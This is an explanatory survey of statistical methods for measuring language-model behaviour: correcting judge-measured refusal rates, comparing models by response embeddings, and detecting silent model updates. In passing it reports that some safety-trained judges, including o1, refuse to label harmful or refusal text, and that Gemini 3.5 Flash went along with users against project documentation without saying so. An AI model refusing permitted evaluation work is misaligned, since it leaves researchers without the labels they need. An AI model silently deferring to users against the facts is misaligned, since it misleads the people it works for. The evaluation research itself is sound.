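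*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the weights of classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It leaves out one dataset at a time, retrains the classifier and divides each new weight by the old one. A ratio near 1 means the feature is useful across datasets, whereas a small or negative ratio suggests it depended on the missing dataset. The paper applies this method to features chosen to be interpretable. For response vectors, whose individual numbers are not interpretable, the change in accuracy is easier to interpret than the weight ratios.

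### Correcting a measured rate

Even a good classifier gives a biased estimate of how common a behaviour is. Let its sensitivity, Se, be the share of true refusals that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, the share of other responses that it leaves unflagged. If the true refusal rate is θ, the share of responses flagged is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

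θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose a classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity flags 14 percent of responses as refusals. The estimated true refusal rate is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09/0.85, or about 10.6 percent. In 1,000 responses, that means about 106 refusals, of which the classifier flags about 95. It also wrongly flags about 45 of the 894 other responses, for a total of 140.

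A classifier's false positives and false negatives can nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1 percent of the skills. Correcting for its sensitivity of 82.5 percent and specificity of 94.2 percent gave a rate of 26.5 percent.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled. If the 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity in the refusal example each come from 100 labelled responses, and the measured refusal rate of 14 percent comes from 1,000 responses, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 16 percent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because non-refusals are much more common than refusals. Labelling 400 non-refusals instead of 100 would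 narrow the interval to about 7 to 14 percent, whereas labelling more refusals would hardly narrow it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing the labelling effort between the two groups.

Small calibration sets can make a comparison inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates in two experimental conditions using 48 labelled examples for each. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to show which condition had the higher rate.

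### When the correction breaks down

The formula gives a negative rate if the classifier flags fewer responses than expected from false alarms alone. For example, if a classifier with 95 percent specificity flags 4 percent of responses, the estimated rate is (0.04 − 0.05)/0.85, or −1.2 percent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. Reporting zero is reasonable, but the true rate may still be above zero, so the interval matters more than the estimate.

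*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which means the classifier barely beats guessing. If both are 55 percent, the correction divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by ten points.

A measured rate of zero is hard to interpret if the classifier or judge has low sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-service agents that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported no failures in one test. A judge that catches each failure with probability 0.2 has a 33 percent chance of missing all five failures in a batch (0.8⁵).

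The most common mistake is probably to measure a classifier's error rates on one model's responses and reuse them for another model. Suppose two models both refuse 10 percent of prompts, but the second hedges more, so the classifier's specificity is 95 percent on the first and 90 percent on the second. With 90 percent sensitivity on both, it flags 13.5 and 18 percent of their responses. Correcting both figures with the first model's error rates gives 10 and 15.3 percent, although the true refusal rates are equal. Khorramrouz and Levy's method could have this problem, because each evaluated model labelled its own responses in the second step.

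The classifier's or judge's error rates can also vary between topics or levels of harm within one model's responses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) therefore recommends drawing the calibration set by the same random procedure as the responses being measured. To compare models, the evaluator should draw a separate calibration set from each model's responses.

With such a sample, the evaluator can use a simpler correction that doesn't require the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose people find refusals in 11 percent of 200 randomly chosen responses, while the classifier flags 15 percent of the same 200 and 14 percent of the full set. The corrected estimate is the human rate plus the classifier's rate on the full set minus its rate on the sample, or 11 + (14 − 15) = 10 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refinement,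 PPI++, which multiplies the difference between the classifier's two rates by a factor chosen to reduce the estimate's variance.

### Embeddings compared with judges

A judge needs only instructions, whereas a classifier on response vectors needs labelled examples. With enough examples, the classifier can be better and far cheaper. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 encoders with ten language models on 37 tasks. On classification, the best encoder scored 90.8 out of 100 and the best language model 85.2. Running all the tasks cost about $0.11 with a leading encoder and $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model overall.

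The comparison favours the encoders because they had labelled training examples for classification, while the language models had none. The $0.11 figure also excludes the cost of labelling. The classification tasks used texts such as film reviews and banking queries, where the topic or tone often reveals the label, so the results are weaker evidence about detecting flattery or evasion in a chatbot's answers.

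Similarity scores did much worse than a judge in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026), which introduces NameRank, a measure of how widely language models know a person, tool or other named thing. Li and Shi asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 names. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compared each answer with a reference description and decided whether it contained a specific true fact that the question didn't give away. A name's NameRank is the share of models whose answers passed.

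Li and Shi also computed the cosine similarity between each answer and its reference. The mean was 0.88 for the 84,518 answers that passed and 0.80 for the 43,831 that failed but were not refusals. Many of these failed answers were fabricated. The two groups overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them. For example, if the groups were equal in size and the scores in each had a standard deviation of 0.08, the best threshold would classify only 69 percent of answers correctly. An invented biography of a computer scientist still discusses computer science, so its vector is close to that of the real biography.

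The judge defined both groups, so this comparison can't reveal the judge's errors. Li and Shi checked for those by asking models about fictional people and tools, for which any pass would be an error. The pass rate was at most 2 percent. It was 6 percent for fictional papers with descriptive titles, because models could guess some of the content from the title.

Li and Shi then had two other judges label 538 of the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with Gemini 94 percent of the time, but GPT-5.1 was stricter and passed 42 percent of the answers, compared with Gemini's 57 percent. Li and Shi argue that this doesn't affect their findings because all three judges ranked the groups of names in the same order. But the gaps between groups changed. Open-source software projects scored 30 points higher than computer science faculty with Gemini as the judge, and 45 points higher with GPT-5.1.

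### A trained encoder as a judge

An encoder can judge correctness much better if it processes the answer and the reference together. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder this way on about a million sets of a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer. Attention can then compare individual tokens of the two answers, whereas cosine similarity compares the answers only after the encoder has compressed each one separately.

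The encoder has 210 million parameters but performed about as well as general language models up to 70 times larger. Leaving one family of models out of the training data usually lowered the encoder's accuracy on that family by less than two percentage points. A language model supplied the training and test labels, and people agreed with those labels 97.5 percent of the time in a check of 3,212 annotations. The method needs a reference answer for every question, so it suits exam questions better than open-ended advice.

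The same study found that rules for extracting a final answer can distort comparisons between models. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in a ranking of 36 models under rule-based scoring, although many of its answers were correct.

### Errors and costs of judges

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), even the best combination of judge and instructions reached an F1 of about 96 percent. Detailed criteria and examples helped most of the larger models but few of the smaller ones, and having a second judge check the first was largely ineffective. An evaluator therefore needs human labels to find out how often a judge is wrong, and can use them to correct the measured rate, as with a classifier.

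Some judges refuse to label harmful text. The same paper advises against using judges with strict safety training or content filters for such material, and von Recum and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 because it often refused to classify refusals. If a judge mostly declines to label the worst responses, leaving out the unlabelled ones will make the evaluated model look safer than it is. Any response a judge declines to label should go to another judge or a person.

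At the 2024 prices that von Recum and colleagues used, labelling 1,000 refusals cost about half a cent with their classifier and $10 with GPT-4o, whose prompts included descriptions and examples of the categories. At those rates, labelling the 320,000 responses that Qiao and colleagues collected would cost $1.60 with the classifier and $3,200 with GPT-4o. A common compromise is to have a judge label a few thousand responses, train a classifier on those labels and check it against human labels. The classifier will reproduce the judge's systematic errors, so the human labels have to come from people who haven't seen the judge's labels.

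### Designing responses that are easy to count

The evaluator can sometimes avoid most of this work by changing the task. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes three designs that need different amounts of interpretation. Tests run through a chat interface cost a median of three cents per model, and the agent tests cost about two dollars per configuration.

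The first design restricts the reply so that a program can count it exactly. Parikh asked 45 models yes-or-no questions about a choice between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Each model answered a neutral question and a version that invited agreement, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" Parikh repeated the questions with the options swapped, so that a preference for one name wouldn't look like agreement with the user. Adding "right?" changed the rate of agreement by between −32 and +32 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding "maybe?" raised it in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average.

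Exact matching removes scoring errors, but a one-word reply may not predict what the model would do in an ordinary conversation. Wording also matters, as the difference between "right?" and "maybe?" shows.

The second design keeps the model's free-text responses and counts specific features in them. A person reads some transcripts and writes a list of codes, such as whether the model apologizes. Judge models from several companies apply the codes, and a person codes a sample without seeing the judges' labels. In a study of how models respond to social pressure, agreement with the human coder (Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level) was between 0.80 and 0.87 for most of the codes behind the main findings. It was only 0.54 for whether a model cites its own nature or rules, so the finding that Google's models do this three times as often as the average model is less secure than the others.

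The third design records what an agent does. Parikh gave coding agents small software projects with hidden checks and compared the agents' changes with what they told the user. In one test, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Google's own software, and in all six when it ran in another program, OpenCode. Even if all twelve replies were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the comparison needs more runs.

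### Matching the method to the behaviour

The table lists a reasonable first choice for each kind of behaviour. Researchers still need to check each choice against human labels of their own study's responses.

| Behaviour | First choice | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted reply, such as yes or no | Keyword rule | An exact match needs no interpretation |
| A dose, price or date | Keyword rule that extracts the number | Encoders often miss changed numbers |
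| An agent's actions | Keyword rule applied to its logs | The agent's own account may be incomplete |
| The general topic or tone of a response | Embeddings | Both usually run through the whole text |
| Refusals in a very large set of responses | Embeddings with a trained classifier | The labels must cover several models and topics |
| Whether two short answers mean the same | Entailment model | Long answers differ in too many details |
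| Whether a response supports one fixed statement | Entailment model | The statement must be specific |
| The reason for a refusal | Judge | It needs the prompt as well as the response |
| A changed recommendation in long advice | Judge | The instructions must define what counts as a change |
| Factual accuracy | Judge | It needs a source or reference answer |

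## Comparing models and detecting change

When several models answer the same prompts, an evaluator can compare the models using their response vectors. Each model's vectors form a table with one row per prompt, and two models are close if their matching rows are close. An evaluator can also check whether a deployed model has changed by comparing its old and new versions in the same way.

### The data kernel perspective space

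Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, use such tables to predict properties of models whose weights and training data are hidden. The data kernel perspective space is a map on which each model is a point. Building and using it takes six steps:

1. Put the same m prompts to n models and collect r replicates of each response.
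2. Embed every response with the same encoder.
3. Average the replicates' vectors for each model and prompt. The averages for model i form a table X̄_i with m rows.
4. Compute the distance between every two models, D_ij = (1/m)‖X̄_i − X̄_j‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
5. Place the models as points in a few dimensions so that the distances between the points match D as closely as possible. This is called multidimensional scaling.
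6. Use the models with a known property, such as a toxicity score, to predict it for the others from their positions.

For example, suppose an encoder gives each response a single number and there are two prompts. Models A, B and C have the averages (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8). A and B are ½√(9 + 16) = 2.5 apart, as are B and C, and A and C are 5 apart, so the three models fit on a line at 0, 2.5 and 5. A fourth model, whose toxicity nobody has measured, has the averages (6, 7). It is 0.5 from C and about 2.1 from B, so the simplest prediction is that it has the same toxicity as C.

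### Predicting a model's properties

In their first experiment, Helm and colleagues made 550 versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with a different sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher placed before every prompt. Half of the sentences concerned his work in statistics and half his support for eugenics. The researchers wanted to predict how often each version would answer yes when asked whether Fisher was great. Responses to 100 other questions about Fisher separated the two groups of versions on the map. Predictions from the nearest neighbour improved with more prompts and more models, though extra models helped little when there were few prompts.

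The second experiment tested whether the map could reveal what a model had been trained on. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model 50 times, each time on 500 questions and answers from Yahoo Answers. Half of the training sets included questions about politics, which stood in for sensitive data. Ten political prompts separated the two groups of models about as well as 50 prompts on unrelated subjects. With ten political prompts, a model's position also correlated with the amount of political data in its training set (Kendall's τ = 0.42), but with ten unrelated prompts it hardly did (τ = 0.08). How well models can be compared therefore depends heavily on whether the prompts elicit the behaviour of interest.

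The third experiment used 58 base, fine-tuned and merged models. Given enough prompts, a model's nearest neighbour on the map predicted its toxicity and bias better than both the average of all the other models and the average of the models directly related to it by fine-tuning or merging. But many of the models were close relatives, so a near-copy was often available. The prompts for the map also came from the same datasets as those for the toxicity and bias scores. Predictions could be worse for a model from a new family, or with different prompts.

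### What the guarantees cover

All three experiments used one response per prompt, although the theory behind the method requires many. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) prove in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* that the estimated map approaches the map of the models' true average responses as the number of responses per prompt grows. The main condition is that the variance of the response vectors within a prompt, averaged over prompts, grows more slowly than the number of responses per prompt. Language models should meet this condition because their responses have a maximum length, which limits the variance.

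The guarantee is weaker than it seems when the number of prompts, m, also grows. The sum of squared differences over the prompts grows roughly in proportion to m, so its square root grows like √m. Dividing by m then shrinks every distance towards zero, and all the models converge on one point. With a fixed set of prompts, the division only changes the map's scale. In *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026) divide by √m instead, which keeps the distances stable.

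With that scaling, the effect of noise between replicates is easy to calculate. Let v_i be the variance of model i's response vectors within a prompt, averaged over prompts, and let Δ_ij be the distance between the true averages of models i and j. Then

E[D_ij²] = Δ_ij² + (v_i + v_j)/r.

More replicates reduce the second term, but more prompts do not. If all models are equally variable, the term adds the same amount to every squared distance and leaves the nearest neighbours unchanged, which may be why single responses worked in the experiments. A model that is more variable than the others will look further from all of them.

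The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the error for a finite number of models. With high probability, the error is at most a multiple of n/√(mr) + Γ/r, where Γ is an upper limit on the variance. With a fixed set of prompts, the guarantee requires the number of replicates to grow faster than the square of the number of models, so ten times as many models would need over a hundred times as many replicates. In a test with Gemma-2-2b-it and two prompts, the error fell from 0.0133 with 8 models to 0.0064 with 35, always below the bound. But the theorem only proves that suitable constants exist, and Acharyya and colleagues chose the constants in their simulations themselves, so an evaluator can't yet use the bound to calculate how many replicates a study needs.

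When the number of responses is limited, adding prompts may be more useful than adding replicates. In the 2024 paper, Acharyya and colleagues compared prompted versions of Llama-3-8B using up to 174 prompts and 50 replicates. For a similar total number of responses, using more prompts produced a map closer to the one based on all the data than using more replicates did.

### Thirty-two models on one map

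The August 2026 study by Qiao and colleagues covers 32 models released between 2019 and 2026, in six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Its 10,000 prompts come from 13 public benchmarks, including mathematics problems, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions. The distance between two models is the average distance between their Qwen3-Embedding-8B vectors for the same prompt.

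For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same family, compared with about five expected by chance. Newer models also tended to be closer, on average, to models in other families (r = −0.52 between release date and average distance), which the researchers describe as evidence that models are becoming more alike.

They repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Method | Rank correlation with the main distances | Models nearest to their own family |
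|---|---|---|
| Main method | | 21 |
| Main component of the prompt-by-prompt distances | 0.92 | 17 |
| Pattern of distances among each model's own responses | 0.77 | 14 |
| Token vectors compared without pooling | 0.98 | Not reported |
| Three other encoders | 0.92–0.93 | 19–22 |

The Gromov–Wasserstein method, which is based on each model's own responses, doesn't match responses by prompt, so a lower correlation is unsurprising. It also used only 256 of the prompts. The fall over time appeared with every method.

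The encoder and the formula are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But every method used the same 320,000 responses, so none of these checks could reveal a problem with the responses.

Two outliers, both released fairly early in this set, may also account for part of the trend. GPT-2, from 2019, was an average distance of 88.5 from the other models, while the closest pair was 6.8 apart. The other outlier, Qwen-2.5-72B, dates from September 2024. Recomputing the correlation without these two models would show how much it depends on them.

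### One response per prompt

The study's main limitation is that each model answered each prompt only once. If two identical models answer a prompt with +1 or −1 at random, their answers match half the time (distance 0) and differ half the time (distance 2). The expected distance between single answers is therefore 1, even though the models are the same. Averaging over 10,000 prompts would estimate this distance precisely but would not bring it closer to zero.

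If we replace one of the models with one that always answers 0, the expected distance between single answers is still 1. The two models also have the same average answer, 0, so they would be at the same point in the data kernel perspective space, although they never give the same answer.

Energy distance separates the two cases. If X and X′ are independent answers from one model, and Y and Y′ are independent answers from the other, it is

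2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|.

This is twice the average distance between the models minus the average distance within each model. For the two random models, it is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. For the random model and the one that always answers 0, it is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1.

| Pair of models | Single answers | Average answers | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer +1 or −1 at random | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One answers +1 or −1, the other always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

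For response vectors, the formula uses straight-line distance in place of the absolute difference. Energy distance is zero only when the two distributions of vectors are the same. The evaluator needs at least two replicates per model and prompt to estimate it, because otherwise there are no distances between responses from the same model to subtract.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a related measure that uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, instead of a distance. Its square is

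E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

A common kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, the squared MMD is 0 for the two random models and 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355 for the second pair. The result depends on σ, whereas energy distance has no such setting.

The token-level check in the 32-model study also uses MMD, but it compares the tokens of one response with those of another rather than comparing sets of replicates, so it doesn't remove the noise between replicates.

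That noise could contribute to the downward trend. Suppose two older models each answer +1 or −1 at random, and two newer ones each answer +0.5 or −0.5. The expected distance between single answers falls from 1 to 0.5 because the newer models vary less, but the energy distance is 0 for both pairs because the two models in each pair have the same distribution of answers. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their distances include this variability. A second response from each model to each prompt would let them subtract it, but would require another 320,000 responses.

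### Could length or format explain the trend?

The study doesn't control for answer length or format, and either could produce the trend. If one model answers a multiple-choice question with "B" and another explains its reasoning before choosing B, their vectors could be far apart even though they chose the same option. If developers have increasingly trained their models to answer in a similar style, the distances would fall even if the models agreed no more often than before.

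Length can also affect the size of a pooled vector, because averaging more token vectors cancels out more of their differences. The main method does not normalize the vectors, so differences in size affect its results. The Gromov–Wasserstein method still found the trend using cosines, which ignore size, so vector size can't be the only cause. But format can also change a vector's direction, so it could still affect the cosines.

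Models may also be growing more alike because they are learning the right answers to the same questions. If two models each get half of the benchmark questions right, and their errors are independent, both are right on 25 percent of the questions. At 90 percent accuracy, both are right on 81 percent. But this kind of similarity is weak evidence about their answers to open-ended requests, which are the subject of the Artificial Hivemind dispute.

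To test these explanations, an evaluator could reduce the effect of style by comparing only responses of similar length or by asking every model for the final answer alone. The evaluator could also extract the answers and count how often two models make the same mistake, which would distinguish models that are becoming more alike from models that are only becoming more accurate.

Qiao and colleagues also prove that models must behave similarly if they have learned similar target distributions well and their training covered the kinds of prompts in the test. They didn't measure how closely the 32 models meet these conditions, so this is only a possible explanation for the trend.

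### Testing a deployed model for change

A provider can update a hosted model without telling its users. To detect this, the evaluator keeps the prompts, temperature, system prompt and length limit constant. Before any suspected change, the evaluator collects two batches on different days, each with several responses per prompt. The evaluator then tests a third batch, collected later.

For each prompt, the evaluator computes the energy distance between the first and third batches, then averages these distances across prompts to get a statistic T. T will usually differ from zero by chance alone, so a permutation test estimates how large it would be if nothing had changed. The evaluator randomly shuffles the old and new labels among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the group sizes the same, and recomputes T. If b of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original T, the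 p-value is (b + 1)/1,000, or 0.005 when b = 4.

The shuffling has to stay within each prompt, because otherwise the two groups would contain different mixtures of prompts. The test also needs enough responses. Three old and three new responses can be split in only 20 ways, and swapping the two groups leaves the distance unchanged, so a single prompt can't give a p-value below 0.1. With ten prompts there are 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion.

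The control is the same test applied to the first two batches. Both come from the old version, so low p-values should be rare. If they are common, something other than the model differs between batches, such as a date in the system prompt or a new version of the encoder. The evaluator has to fix that before attributing any difference to the model.

Regular monitoring also needs a strict threshold. Testing an unchanged model every week at the 5 percent level would give an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. A threshold of 0.001 would reduce this to about one every 19 years, but it requires more than 999 shuffles, because 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

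Other statistics can replace energy distance. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses label shuffling with MMD and with Hotelling's T², a test that compares averages. Hotelling's test would miss the difference between a model that answers +1 and −1 equally often and one that always answers 0. The paper's own test counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. With 100 old responses to a prompt as reference points and 100 new responses to compare, the count expected by chance is 100 × 99/199, or about 50. A count of 80 would suggest that the old and new responses differ. Zakharov and colleagues designed the test to detect hallucinations and machine-written text, so it still needs testing on model updates.

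### Detecting change without embeddings

Simple measurements of the text can also reveal a change. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) reduced each response to one number, such as its word count, a sentiment score or its perplexity, which measures how poorly an older model, GPT-2, predicts the text. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the numbers from two sets of responses. The test's statistic is the largest difference between the sets in the share of values below any given point. For example, if 70 percent of old responses and 50 percent of new ones are under 100 words, the statistic is at least 0.2.

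Five OpenAI models each wrote 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. Perplexity distinguished all four pairs of consecutive models in the series. Control tests comparing two halves of each model's output produced no false alarms in five tests. Word count, sentiment and the number of long words also separated the models well. Readability and the number of common verbs were less reliable.

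These were easy cases because the models were separate products and the four older ones ranged in size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. A silent update might change much less.

Dima and colleagues also considered a model that changes while the evaluator is still collecting responses. They mixed texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and compared mixtures of 22,000 texts that contained slightly different shares of each. Perplexity gave these results:

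| Difference in the share of texts from each model | Detected |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0 of 2 |
| 4 percentage points | 2 of 2 |
| 5 percentage points | 2 of 2 |

Detection rates would probably be lower in real monitoring. Each model had written only 22,000 texts, so the mixtures in each pair shared most of their texts. Two fresh samples would differ more by chance. In the controls, the statistic for two halves of one model's output reached 0.015, the same as for mixtures that differed by 4 points, though the halves were smaller samples.

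The study's figures still give a rough idea of how many responses are needed. The statistic between the two full models was 0.365, and with samples of size N, the statistic must exceed about 1.36√(2/N) to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 100 texts per version, that threshold is 0.19, so the test would usually detect a complete replacement like this one. A 4-point difference would give a statistic of about 0.04 × 0.365 = 0.015. The threshold falls that low only with about 17,000 texts per sample, and even then the test would often miss the difference by chance.

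Another result shows why both samples need identical processing. The perplexity of the whole collection was 7.46 for text-davinci-003 and 5.83 for its replacement, so a mixture of the two models' texts should fall between those values. Yet replacing 1 percent of the older model's texts with the newer model's raised the perplexity to 8.95. Something besides the new texts must have changed, perhaps the order in which the software joined the texts. An evaluator who looked only at the overall perplexity would have reported a large change for the wrong reason.

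Pooling responses to different prompts can also hide a change. If an update makes reviews longer and tweets shorter, the overall distribution of lengths may barely change. Testing each kind of prompt separately avoids this. Dima and colleagues describe ways to combine several tests, including the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

### Finding out what changed

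A low p-value is evidence that the responses changed, but it doesn't identify which behaviour changed. With enough replicates, the test can detect a new greeting or a switch to bullet points as easily as a new willingness to give dangerous advice. A real change can still produce a high p-value if the encoder is insensitive to it or the prompts don't elicit it.

The energy distances for individual prompts are a good place to start. Suppose the average over 200 prompts is 0.02. If all 200 distances are near 0.02, the update may have changed the model's general style. If ten are at 0.4 and the rest are at zero, the average is also 0.02, but the change is confined to a few subjects. If those ten prompts all concern medication, the evaluator can investigate how the model's responses on that subject changed.

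If nothing has changed and the evaluator tests 200 prompts separately at the 5 percent level, about ten will appear to have changed by chance. One solution is to select prompts using half of the replicates and test them again using the other half. The evaluator then reads old and new responses to the confirmed prompts side by side, without knowing which version produced each one.

After reading the responses, an evaluator may suspect, for example, that the new version refuses questions about medication more often. To test this, the evaluator collects fresh responses from both versions and compares their refusal rates, using people, a classifier or a judge to identify refusals. If the old version is no longer available, the evaluator can use saved responses from it that played no part in choosing the prompts. When using a classifier or judge, the evaluator needs to measure its error rates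 separately for each version, as with two different models.

The evaluator can also test a suspected cause by removing it. If the new version uses more bullet points, for example, the evaluator can strip the formatting from both versions' responses, embed them again and recompute T. If T falls to the level of the control, formatting probably accounts for most of the difference the test detected. If T stays high, the evaluator should look for another cause.

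A monitoring set may not need thousands of prompts. In the token-level analysis by Qiao and colleagues, one component explained 63 percent of the variation between prompts in how pairs of models differed, and five components explained 77 percent. They suggest that a small set of well-chosen prompts might be enough, but they have not tested such a set. Prompts chosen because they separated earlier models could miss a new kind of change, so the set should also include prompts for each behaviour the evaluator cares about, even if earlier models did not differ on them.
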